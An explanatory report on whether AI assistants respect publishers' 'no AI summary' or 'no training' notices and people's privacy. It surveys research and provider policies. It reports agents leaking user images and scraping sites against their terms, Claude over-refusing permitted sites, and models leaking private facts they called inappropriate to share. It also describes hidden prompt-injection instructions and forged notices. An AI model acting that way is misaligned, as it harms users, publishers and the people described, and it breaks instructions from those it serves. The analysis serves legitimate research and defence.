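The model generates its reply from the reader's request and the story together. The story affects this reply and later ones in the same conversation, as long as its text stays in the context window. When another user asks something, the story is not in the context and the model's weights are the same as before.

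For a translation into French, x is "translate this into French"; for a summary, it is "give me the main points"; and for a question answered by retrieval, it might be "how often did the patient go to hospital?" Only x differs in the formula, so a provider that wants to allow translation but refuse summaries has to examine the request or the reply.

A request for one use can produce another. A reader who asks for "a French version that fits on my phone screen" is asking for a translation but will get a summary. If a document may be translated but not summarized, software would have to compare the reply with the original as well as check the request. Training is harder to detect, because neither the request nor the reply shows whether the provider will later train on them.

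### Does reading a document amount to training on it?

A provider could object that the two formulas exaggerate the difference, because a document in the input also changes how the model behaves. Google researchers made this comparison exact. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied one block of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The block has an attention layer, A, which combines information from the surrounding words, and then a small network whose first set of parameters is a matrix W. They proved that the block's output for a word x with a context C equals its output without the context but with a changed W:

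```
T_W(C, x) = T_(W + Δ)(x)

Δ = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²
```

Multiplying W + Δ by A(x), the attention layer's output without the document, gives W·A(C, x), which is what the original parameters produce with the document present. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this result to blocks closer to those in real models.

The theorem does not make translation a form of training. The weight update Δ depends on x, so it is different for each word, and Dherin and colleagues describe it as belonging to a computation "that is never performed on the hardware". The provider's servers still hold the original weights W and use them for the next user. But the theorem does rule out distinguishing training from run-time use by saying that only training shapes a model's behaviour. The two differ in how long the influence lasts and whom it reaches.

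Dherin and colleagues also approximated the changing updates with a single fixed "thought patch" that could replace part of the input. If a provider stored such a patch for the patient's story and loaded it in later conversations, the story's influence would then be in the weights.

### Adapters and test-time training

Long documents are slow and expensive for a model to process, and the model has to process them again for each new question unless the software saves some of the work. Companies would therefore benefit from processing a document once and keeping the result in a compact form, and researchers have looked for ways to do this.

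One approach is test-time training, in which the model continues to train on the text it is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, update the model like this as it moves through a text:

```
W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))
```

This update uses the training equation, with the loss ℓ_t on the next stretch of text in place of the loss on a whole document. The models have 3 billion parameters, and the method updates only some layers in the last quarter of the network. On inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it was 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that attends to the whole text. Every new text starts from the same initial parameters, so if the provider discards the updated ones after the conversation, the story affects only one reader's answers.

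Another approach puts the document into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the software adds to a model's own. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, H, that turns a document into an adapter in less than a second:

```
θ_d = θ + H(d)
```

This method takes no gradient step on the document, yet the resulting model can answer questions about the text when it is no longer in the input. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text. The model could normally handle about 8,000 tokens, but with an adapter it found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On a standard reading test, the model with an adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its input.

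In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested adapters on material closer to the patient's story, using detailed fictional patient records and multiple-choice questions. The model answered 37.5% of the questions correctly without the record, 87.4% with the record in its input, and 75.3% with only an adapter trained on the record. Each adapter was trained intensively on a single record, so this is weak evidence of how much a large model would retain of one web page among billions. But it shows that an adapter can hold much of what a patient would want kept private.

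In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the documents also made it worse at unrelated tests, such as mathematics and coding. An adapter, by contrast, is a separate file that the provider can remove, though it has to remember to do so. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) combined a document's adapter with less and less of the model's working copy of the text. The adapter added little while most of the copy remained, but became the main source of information about the document once nearly all of the copy was gone. So a provider that deleted the reader's chat but kept an adapter made from it would still hold the story in a usable form.

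| Method | What changes | Whose answers the story affects | What the provider must delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run-time use | Nothing in the model | One reader's | The chat and any saved copies |
| Test-time training | Some of the parameters, temporarily | One reader's, if the changes don't outlast the chat | The updated parameters as well |
| Document adapter | Extra parameters in a separate file | Anyone's for whom the provider loads the file | The adapter as well |
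| Training the shared model | The model's own parameters | Potentially every user's | The model, and later models built from it |

### Chat logs

Run-time use most often becomes training when the provider keeps the conversation and includes it in the next round of training, which requires none of these methods. The reader's settings determine whether the provider can do this, and most large providers allow it by default.

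OpenAI enables data sharing by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic says users choose whether to allow training on their chats, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported after the 2025 policy change that the company had already turned the setting on. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also use conversations by default, while Meta's rules vary by country.

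| Assistant | Default for personal accounts | What can still enter training after the user opts out | Chats that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on | Earlier chats; whole conversations on which the user gives feedback | Temporary chats |
| Claude | Training on, unless the user declines | Chats flagged for safety review; conversations on which the user gives feedback | Incognito chats |
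| Gemini | Training on while Keep Activity is on | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of recent chats | Temporary chats |
| Copilot, Grok | Training on | Data shared before the change | |
| Meta AI | Depends on the country; people in the EU can object | Data shared before the change | |

Training opt-outs cover different things at different companies. OpenAI's applies only to new conversations, so a story translated before the user opted out can still be used for training. Anthropic's also keeps earlier chats out of future training. Google's still allows the company to anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services.

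Companies also differ in what they count as part of a chat. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services but includes data it collects through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. If the reader opens the charity's page in Chrome and asks Claude about it there, the story may enter training. Google's activity records include information from websites people visit with Gemini.

OpenAI leaves chats from business accounts out of training by default, which shows that providers can separate training from uses such as translation when they want to. A hospital employee with a business account could translate the story without adding it to OpenAI's training data, but a patient with a free account would first have to find the setting that turns training off.

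Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that, before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. The filter might remove the patient's name from the French translation but would leave the rest of the story.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken 53 images that users uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). All the images came from accounts that allowed training. OpenAI said that it could not link them to users, and it had most of them taken down. People had given ChatGPT these images to get an answer, and their consent to training exposed the images to a risk that no settings page had described.

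### Feedback, memory and imported chats

Feedback can include conversations that the reader never meant to share. A reader who has switched off Keep Activity might ask Gemini to translate the patient's story in the morning and report a bad recipe that evening. Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them, to help explain the report. Reviewers may then read the story, and Google may keep it for up to three years and use it to develop its machine-learning technology.

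When ChatGPT saves a detail from a chat to memory, it stores text that the software can add to the input of a later conversation. Unlike training, this does not change the model's parameters θ. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists memory and model improvement as separate controls, and switching off one leaves the other on. But if the reader later turned training back on, and the provider treated saved memories as part of any conversation that used them, a detail about the patient from a protected chat could enter the training data through a new chat.

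Gemini also lets people import their chats from other assistants, and Google counts them as activity. A reader who had opted out of training at OpenAI could therefore import old conversations into Gemini and make the story available for training at Google without thinking about training again.

### Training on answers about a document

A company can also train a model on a document's contents without ever showing it the document. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Charakorn and colleagues describe a version called context distillation, in which the teacher has the document and the student doesn't:

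```
minimise   KL( p_θ(y | d, x)  ‖  p_θs(y | x) )
```

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model. The teacher, with parameters θ, answers a question x with the document d in its input. Training then adjusts the student's parameters, θ_s, until the student gives similar answers with only x in its input.

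A model can also write the questions. Rakotonirina and colleagues had one model write 20 questions about each passage and another answer them with access to the passage, then trained their adapters on the questions and answers. They cite recent work finding that models learn new facts better from such synthetic data than from the original text. So a company could keep every copy of the charity's page out of its training data, train on questions and answers about the page instead, and end up with a model that has learned the story better than it would have from the page itself.

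These experiments used benchmark documents. They show that the technique works, but not that providers apply it to pages whose publishers refuse training. Chat logs already contain similar text, though, since a model generated both the reader's French translation and the summary from the story. A filter that searched the log for the charity's English sentences would remove the original but leave the translation and the summary.

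### The standards group's definitions

In April 2026, the IETF's AI preferences group agreed that a refusal of training should apply wherever retrieval feeds back into training. The current draft, by Keller and Thomson, is consistent with this because it excludes anything that counts as AI training from the category of AI use. A site that allows answers but refuses training has therefore not given permission to train on the log.

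The members also worried that a company could train a model for one purpose and later reuse it for another. They compared a narrow definition of training, which covered models designed for or capable of generating content, with a broad one that covered AI models in general. According to the IETF minutes, some argued that a definition based on a model's "design purpose" would invite a "bait-and-switch". For example, a company could train a model to sort documents and then use it to write text. A poll showed a strong preference for the broad definition.

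The drafts have since moved the other way. In August, the definition covered a model "that is used to generate synthetic content", as Keller and Thomson put it. The September draft excludes training a model for exclusively non-generative tasks, even if the model could also generate text. The exclusion has a good reason, since several members didn't want a refusal to stop companies from training spam filters or software that detects images of child abuse, but it brings back part of the original worry.

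When Anthropic flags a chat for safety review, it may use the chat to train models for its safety team, whatever the user's training setting. A chat about a patient's story that mentions an overdose might conceivably be flagged. Training a model only to classify messages as dangerous or harmless would fall outside the draft's definition of training. If a company later used that model to write replies, the exception would no longer apply, but the story would already have shaped the model's parameters.

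A new section of the September draft would require companies that distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or to state which uses are consistent with those preferences. This would help if the classifier went to another company, because that company would learn that it shouldn't use the model to write text. The requirement doesn't cover reuse inside the company that trained the model, and the group hasn't decided whether to keep the section.

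The word "parameters" is also a problem. At the April meeting the group agreed to drop it and "weights" from the definition to avoid technical loopholes. Google's John Mueller also suggested a note that any use that changes or refines a model counts, including adapters. Both later drafts refer to "learned parameters" again, and neither has the note. Taken literally, the definition includes test-time training whose effects end with the conversation. A charity that allowed AI answers but refused training would therefore also refuse an ordinary translation by an assistant that worked that way. The definition might also miss Cartridges, another method that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested. These are blocks of numbers, trained on a document, that the software places before the user's question. They leave the model's parameters unchanged and can stay on a server indefinitely. A definition based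 on how long a change lasts and whose answers it affects would handle both cases more sensibly.

### What the assistant can know

When the reader asks for a French translation, the model's input contains the request, the provider's instructions and the text of the page, including the notice if the software kept it. The model can recognise a request to translate and, later, a request to summarise. But the input doesn't show whether the log will be used for training. The reader's training setting is stored in the account, any thumbs up comes after the reply, and the provider may choose its training data months later under a different policy.

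The provider could add an instruction saying that the chat is exempt from training. The model could repeat this to the reader but couldn't check it, and the statement might stop being true as soon as the reader sent feedback. Without such an instruction, the model has to rely on whatever its training data contained about the provider's policies. That information goes out of date. For example, a version of Claude trained before the 2025 change would have learned that Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default.

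The model can therefore follow the charity's "no AI summaries" rule itself, by not writing one. "No AI training" restricts what the provider does afterwards, so refusing to translate the story would do little to help. By the time the model receives the notice, it has also received the story, and the log will contain both whether it translates or refuses. Refusing would only keep the French translation out of the log.

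An assistant could also warn the reader that the charity has refused training, and suggest a temporary chat or a change of settings. Ideally the warning would come before the story entered the conversation, but the model usually receives the notice only with the page itself. The reader can still delete the chat at that point.

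## Do models obey usage notices in the text they read?

A model that can follow the charity's "no AI summaries" rule won't necessarily do so. The closest experiments tested copyright notices, website terms and a warning addressed to AI agents. None used a notice like the charity's, which allows one use and forbids another.

### Copyright notices in the model's input

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* They took extracts of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and asked a model to repeat, extract part of, paraphrase or translate each one. Each extract came in three versions: with the work's own copyright notice, with only "All Rights Reserved", and with no notice. This produced 43,200 queries. They measured how closely each reply matched the original and had GPT-4 judge whether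 it was a refusal.

Most of the six models did what the user asked. GPT-4 Turbo, the most cautious, refused 53% of requests to repeat a text, 19% of requests to translate and 5% of requests to extract, but never refused to paraphrase. For five of the models, the wording of the notice made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when the text carried "All Rights Reserved", and slightly less still with the work's full notice. Warnings in the user's request also reduced copying. GPT-4 Turbo copied least when the request called the text "copyrighted" and repeated a copyright warning ten times.

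Another team ran a similar test on models that can read images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, gave 12 models pictures of book extracts, news articles, song lyrics and software documentation, with the same four tasks and 50,000 pairs of request and content. Some had no notice. Others had either "All rights reserved" or the work's own notice, placed in the picture or in the accompanying text. The table shows how often four commercial models refused, averaged over the four tasks:

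| Model | No notice | "All rights reserved", in text | Work's own notice, in text | Work's own notice, in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 4% | 0.6% |

A detailed notice in the text worked best for all four models, though it hardly affected Gemini. The other eight models have parameters that anyone can download, and most of them refused less than 5% of requests even with the work's own notice.

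Refusal rates depended more on the task than on the notice. Without a notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat a text and 95% of requests to translate one, but only 8% of requests to paraphrase. Even with a notice, every model refused fewer than 30% of paraphrase requests. This is bad news for the charity, because a summary is more like a paraphrase than a repetition.

The scoring also conflicts with the charity's notice, which allows translation and forbids summaries. Both teams treat translation without permission as a possible infringement, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues count summaries as a legitimate use. A model that refused to translate the patient's story and then summarised it would therefore do well on their benchmark.

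CopyGuard, their proposed remedy, has the same problem. It looks for a copyright notice, searches the web if it finds none, and warns the model when a request seems risky. It raised Claude 3.7's average refusal rate on texts without a notice from 7% to 64%, but it did not block requests for summaries. When a user asks for a full copy, it may suggest a summary instead, which the charity has forbidden.

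A better test for the charity's case would give a model the same story with two opposite notices, one allowing translation but not summary and the other allowing summary but not translation. A model that followed the notices would refuse to summarize the first version and to translate the second, while one that relied on general habits about copyright would refuse the same requests both times.

### Agents that have to find the notice

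In those tests the notice was already in the model's input. An agent, which carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, may have to look for it.

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, asked agents to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were restricted stock photographs that looked much the same. The difference appeared only in each file's metadata, which the agent could open with a tool. With a plain request, the 11 models chose a restricted picture in 38% to 50% of runs. When the user told them to respect copyright, the models still chose one in about 10% to 25% of runs.

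Human participants did about as badly as the best models on the plain request, at 36%, but almost never chose a restricted picture after the reminder. Hui and colleagues also examined 100 of the agents' violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it read the notice but chose the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that a file in the project folder was already licensed.

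Browsing agents often read a site's terms and then break them. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, told six agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping, which means collecting pages automatically. With a plain instruction, five agents almost always went ahead, and the sixth, Grok, held back on 11% of sites. The table shows how often three of them complied when the researchers changed the instruction:

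| Instruction | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to robots.txt and the site's terms | 14% | 42% | 17% |
| Full text of both pasted in | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Pasted text with a strong legal warning | 61% | 86% | 86% |

When GPT-5.2 had only the links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms on 83% of sites, but still scraped most of the sites. In about 70% of the reasons agents gave for violations, they said that robots.txt allowed the visit and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, they misread the terms as permission.

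Claude wrongly refused 16% of the sites that allowed scraping when the user only told it to comply with their rules, and 8% when it had the full text of the terms. Adding the terms therefore did not simply make the agents more cautious. But when the user told it to ignore the rules, Claude refused nearly every site, including 98.5% of those that allowed scraping. It seems to have reacted to the user's wording rather than to the sites' terms.

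*ScrapeBench* counts any visit to a content page as a violation, so it measures whether agents decline the task, not what they do with a page. It also counts a robots.txt rule against a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot as a general ban, although that rule concerns training. The robots.txt choice affects at most 101 sites, because the terms of the other 1,525 prohibit scraping directly.

Agents responded better to a notice written for them. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that greeted them with a message prohibiting automated access and telling AI agents to disconnect. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama, usually failed to register the message. Without the message, the agents finished the task in 98 of 100 trials.

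Unlike "All rights reserved", this notice named the forbidden action, addressed the agent directly and appeared before the agent had done any work. But the experiments also used different tasks and models, so they don't show which feature mattered. The result also concerns access to a server, not the use of a public page.

Munirathinam also tried a milder notice that asked agents only to acknowledge it and continue. The agents continued, but in 100 trials none mentioned the notice to their user.

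### Prompt injection

Developers have good reason to make models wary of instructions in documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, hoping that a model will obey it. For example, an attacker might use white text on a white page to instruct an assistant to forward the user's private messages.

The usual defence ranks instructions by where they come from. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes a version in which instructions from the system's operator outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in third-party content. Third-party content can inform the task, but it can't by itself authorise the model to depart from it. If a reader asks for a summary, refusing because of the charity's notice departs from the task.

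This ranking may explain part of the *ScrapeBench* results. The same terms had much more influence when they appeared in the user's message than when the agent fetched them from the site. The agents may also have read fetched pages less carefully, so the experiment doesn't establish that the ranking caused the difference.

Genuine usage notices even fit some definitions of an attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that reviews what agents are about to do, looks for text that is not ordinary content for its type of source, gives the AI agent instructions, and diverts it from the user's request. "No AI summaries" is an instruction to AI tools that would stop them from doing what the reader asked. The charity could reply that such notices are becoming as ordinary on web pages as copyright lines, but if so, forged notices will look ordinary too.

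*AgentWatcher* (2026), which monitors a model's input for injections, has a rule that would exempt some of these notices. It treats content as benign if it comes from the source the user named, such as an email from Alice when the user asked to read Alice's email. The charity's notice therefore counts as benign if the reader gives the address of the patient's story, but the rule doesn't apply if the assistant finds the story through a search. The rule also exempts a forged notice on any page the reader names.

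A model that ignored every instruction in a document would fail at ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injections, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, which the agent has to do to finish the task.

Obeying a usage notice is also usually much less risky than obeying an attacker's command. If an assistant obeys a forged command to forward private messages, the user permanently loses control of them, whereas a user denied a summary by a forged ban can still open the page. A prompt in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) prohibits agents from performing actions requested only in the content their tools return. A model could follow that rule and still honour the charity's notice, since declining to summarise isn't an action in that sense. Developers could therefore let models obey restrictions more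 readily than commands, as long as losing the answer does the user little harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users, then OpenAI's adjustable guidelines. By default, models should ignore instructions in untrusted text, such as web pages and files. If a user asks the assistant to follow a document's instructions, those instructions gain the user's authority. The October 2025 version takes the same approach to untrusted text, and OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026.

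The *Model Spec* also says that the assistant must respect "creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to help users. The examples in the first version, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* discusses, were requests for song lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. This rule comes from OpenAI, so it outranks the user's request. A copyright notice has no authority of its own, but it can affect the model because it is evidence that OpenAI's rule applies. This helps the charity less, since intellectual property rights probably don't include a right to forbid summaries.

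The January version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) similarly directs Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but it should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about creators' rights and not help anyone infringe them, while accepting that analysis and brief quotation are usually legitimate. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules.

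Under Anthropic's approach, the charity's notice is a fact to consider, while under OpenAI's it has no authority unless the user or one of OpenAI's own rules grants it. Neither approach specifies how much weight a model should give a notice that may be genuine when the only person it can ask is the reader who wants the summary.

### A notice that hides criticism

Suppose a patients' forum has a long discussion of a private dialysis clinic, in which several people describe infections they caught there. Someone from the clinic posts a reply at the end, formatted to look like the site's footer, saying that AI tools may not summarise the discussion. A reader choosing between clinics asks an assistant for the main complaints.

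The model usually receives the page as plain text, without the colours and spacing that would help a person see the line is a comment. The line may match the charity's notice word for word. The model then has to rely on other evidence, such as a username beside the line, the same rule in the forum's published terms, or the same line under other discussions. Another clue is who would benefit from the ban. Here the clinic would, while the patients who wrote the posts presumably want others to read them.

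Robots.txt could help too, because a forum user can't edit it, but the software that fetches the page would have to pass it on to the model. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the fetchers behind Anthropic's, OpenAI's and xAI's search services, and only Anthropic's requested robots.txt. None of the services tested could read text that appears on a page only through JavaScript, so a real notice in a pop-up banner might never reach the model.

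Checking where a notice came from doesn't always show whether a model should follow it. Suppose the clinic has to publish an inspector's report on its own website and adds a ban on AI summaries because the report is damaging. The notice is genuine and the clinic controls the site, but the clinic's reason for the ban is the same as in the forum.

Forged notices can also grant permission. A site that copies the patient's story without asking could add a line allowing any use, including AI training. Users can also paste false terms into a prompt. Imperial and colleagues warn about this because most of their agents stopped checking the live site once the terms were in the prompt. Claude checked robots.txt for every site when it had only the links, but for under 2% of sites when the prompt contained the terms and a legal warning.

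### Obey, ignore or weigh

Developers could have their models obey every notice, ignore every notice, or treat each one as evidence to weigh and report to the user. The policies lead to different results for the charity and the clinic:

| Policy | The charity's notice | The fake notice in the forum | The clinic's notice on the inspector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every notice | Translation but no summary | The reader doesn't hear about the infections | The reader doesn't hear about the findings |
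| Ignore every notice | Translation and summary | The reader gets the complaints | The reader gets the findings |
| Weigh and report | Translation, and a mention of the notice before any summary | The complaints, with a warning about the suspicious line | The findings, with a mention of the notice |

Obeying every notice is the simplest way to protect the patient, and publishers could predict the result. But it would also give every business with bad reviews a reason to post a ban. Forged notices are probably rare now partly because models so often disregard notices, so people would be more tempted to forge them as models became more obedient.

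Ignoring every notice is consistent with the defences against prompt injection and close to what most models in the copyright tests did. It prevents the clinic from hiding anything from the reader, but it also makes the charity's notice useless. The charity may then block assistants altogether, even for the translation it allows.

Weighing each notice handles all three cases best, but the tested models often lacked the skills this requires. Agents in *ScrapeBench* misread terms they had opened, and Munirathinam's agents never reported a notice whose only request was acknowledgement. Developers would probably have to train or instruct models to read terms correctly and report notices. They could also have software fetch a site's terms and put them prominently in the input, labelled with their source. Pasting in the terms improved results in *ScrapeBench*, which suggests that this would help,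 and it would be safer than relying on terms that the user supplies.

Telling the reader about a notice also gives the patient little protection. A reader who has asked for a summary will often still want it after learning that the charity objects. An agent that reads fifty pages overnight has nobody to tell, so it needs a default way to handle each notice it finds.

A reasonable default would depend on what the reader stands to lose. The person who wants the patient's story can read it on the charity's site or ask for it in French, so the assistant could decline the summary, explain why and offer the translation. It could make an exception for a reader who has relied on summaries since a stroke. The person choosing a clinic could come to harm without the summary, so the assistant should provide it and mention the notice. This default requires the model to weigh the interests of the reader,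 the publisher and the people described in the text, which is much harder than recognising a notice. Tests of models' privacy judgement cover part of that ability.

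## Can models judge which information flows are appropriate?

Researchers usually test a model's privacy judgement by giving it a task and someone's private information, then checking what it shares. Many of these tests draw on contextual integrity. Unlike the copyright tests, most of them contain no notice, so the model has to work out what it may share. An assistant faces the same problem when the passages it retrieves from the patient's story don't include the charity's notice.

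### Knowing a norm and following it

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early set of tests. In 270 short stories, somebody confides a secret, such as a rare illness, to a friend. The friend later meets a person who might benefit from hearing it, and the model has to write what the friend says. Crowd workers favoured keeping the secret in 261 of the stories. Even when told to consider privacy, ChatGPT revealed the secret in at least one of ten attempts for 93% of the stories, and GPT-4 did so for 22%. But when asked directly whether it was all right to share the secret, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer for only 4% of the stories and GPT-4 for 6%.

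The researchers also had models summarise 20 invented meetings for everyone who attended. In each meeting, the other attendees discuss a secret about one colleague before that colleague joins. GPT-4's summaries revealed the secret 39% of the time and left out information that everybody needed 10% of the time. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it revealed the secret about as often (40%) and left out needed information about twice as often (21%).

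Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, compared models' answers with their actions more systematically. They collected 493 cases of improper sharing from American privacy rules, crowd workers and research on vulnerable groups, keeping only cases that at least two of three annotators considered privacy-sensitive. For each case, they simulated an assistant that had already searched a user's email, calendar or notes, and the model had to write the final message. In one case, a man's calendar shows that he is having lunch with a recruiter, and the assistant is writing to his manager. They also asked each model directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

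| Model | Said that sharing was unacceptable | Leaked it in the message | Leaked it despite an instruction to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

The privacy instruction hardly changed how useful the messages were or how much they leaked. Llama 3 8B leaked the least of these four models, partly because it did less of the task, for example by promising to send the information separately.

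The first column probably overstates the models' knowledge of the norms, because the right answer to every question was no and a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. Shao and colleagues also designed the cases to provoke leaks, so the other columns don't show how often assistants leak in everyday use. Still, the same models that judged nearly every disclosure inappropriate made 26% to 38% of them.

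The question draws the model's attention to privacy by naming the information and the recipient and asking whether to share, while the user's request mentions only an email that needs writing. Attention isn't the whole explanation, though. In 51% of the ConfAIde cases where ChatGPT revealed a secret, it did so after acknowledging privacy in its written reasoning. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that the listener already knew the secret.

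### Memory and retrieved files

Assistants now keep memories and search files, which gives them far more to leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten invented users with about 147 remembered facts each. The models had to write messages for these users, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. GPT-5 decided which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, playing the roles of someone very worried about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three roles agreed on it.

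A fact counts as violated if the model reveals it in even one message where it doesn't belong, in any of five attempts. GPT-4o violated 15% of the facts but included only 44% of the facts the messages needed. GPT-5 violated 25% and included 57%, while Qwen-3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, violated 69% and included 58%. In one violation, a reply to a financial aid office mentioned a new dose of blood pressure medicine.

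The strict measure suits memory, because one leak to an employer can do the harm. If a model reveals a fact with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each attempt has a 5% chance of a leak, five attempts have about a 23% chance of at least one. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% of facts after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that five repetitions raised leak rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The agents it tested protected card numbers and other identifiers far better than personal preferences and similar details. If someone asked for the patient's story because they have the same illness, the assistant could remember the illness and mention it months later in a letter to their employer.

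*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to document retrieval. It simulated office workers whose assistants search emails, chats and meeting records before writing a message. In one case, a data scientist asks the department head for a larger computing budget. The files contain usage figures, which belong in the request, and a record of how long the scientist spent on video games while the machines were failing. Each case had four facts to include and four to leave out. An AI model generated the facts and labels, and human checkers agreed with the labels 82.5% to 95% of the time.

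| Model | Messages with at least one leak | Sensitive facts leaked | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

Models that included more of the needed facts also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40). When a user listed sources for GPT-5 to consult without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 left out more of what the recipient needed.

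Using a larger model did not reliably solve the problem. In *CIMemories*, larger versions of Qwen-3 at first did better on both measures, but the gains levelled off. In the office test, larger versions of GPT-4.1 included more of the needed facts but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models leak less because they overlook sensitive details in long documents. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the tests give little reason to expect that greater ability alone will be enough.

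Even these tests are simpler than an assistant's normal work. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studies the problem in agents that operate several applications, and *Loose Lips* (2026) extends the memory test to conversations between agents.

### Instructions and checks

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In *CIMemories*, stricter instructions made GPT-5 share less information overall, including facts the recipient needed. In the office test, a general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut the share of GPT-5's messages with leaks from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it included also fell, from 93% to 81%. A more specific instruction told the model to consider the roles of sender and recipient and whether each fact was appropriate. It reduced leaks almost as much, to 22.1%, and GPT-5 still included 84.9% of the needed facts.

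Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a more structured prompt, PrivacyChecker. Before writing a message, the model lists every information flow the message would involve, using the theory's five parameters, and marks each as allowed or withheld, with a reason. On *PrivacyLens*, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%, and Microsoft says the models could still complete their tasks.

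Microsoft also rebuilt some of the cases so that agents worked with live tools such as Gmail. With an ordinary privacy instruction, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of the written cases and 24.3% of the live ones. With PrivacyChecker, it leaked in 7.3% of the written cases and 6.7% of the live ones. PrivacyChecker helped less in tasks that needed three tools instead of two, where o3 leaked in about 16% of both the written and the live cases.

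*PrivacyFlow* (2026) adds a planning step in which the agent considers who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This reduced failures by 53% to 80% but made the agent less useful, to a degree that varied by model. Considering inferences matters for the patient's story because mentioning dialysis reveals the diagnosis.

### Training for better judgement

Developers can also train the judgement into the model. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its replies earn higher scores. They wrote about 700 artificial examples with an automatic process, each listing facts that the reply should include and facts it should leave out. The score was:

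```
   needed facts included       forbidden facts included
  ───────────────────────  −  ──────────────────────────
     all needed facts             all forbidden facts
```

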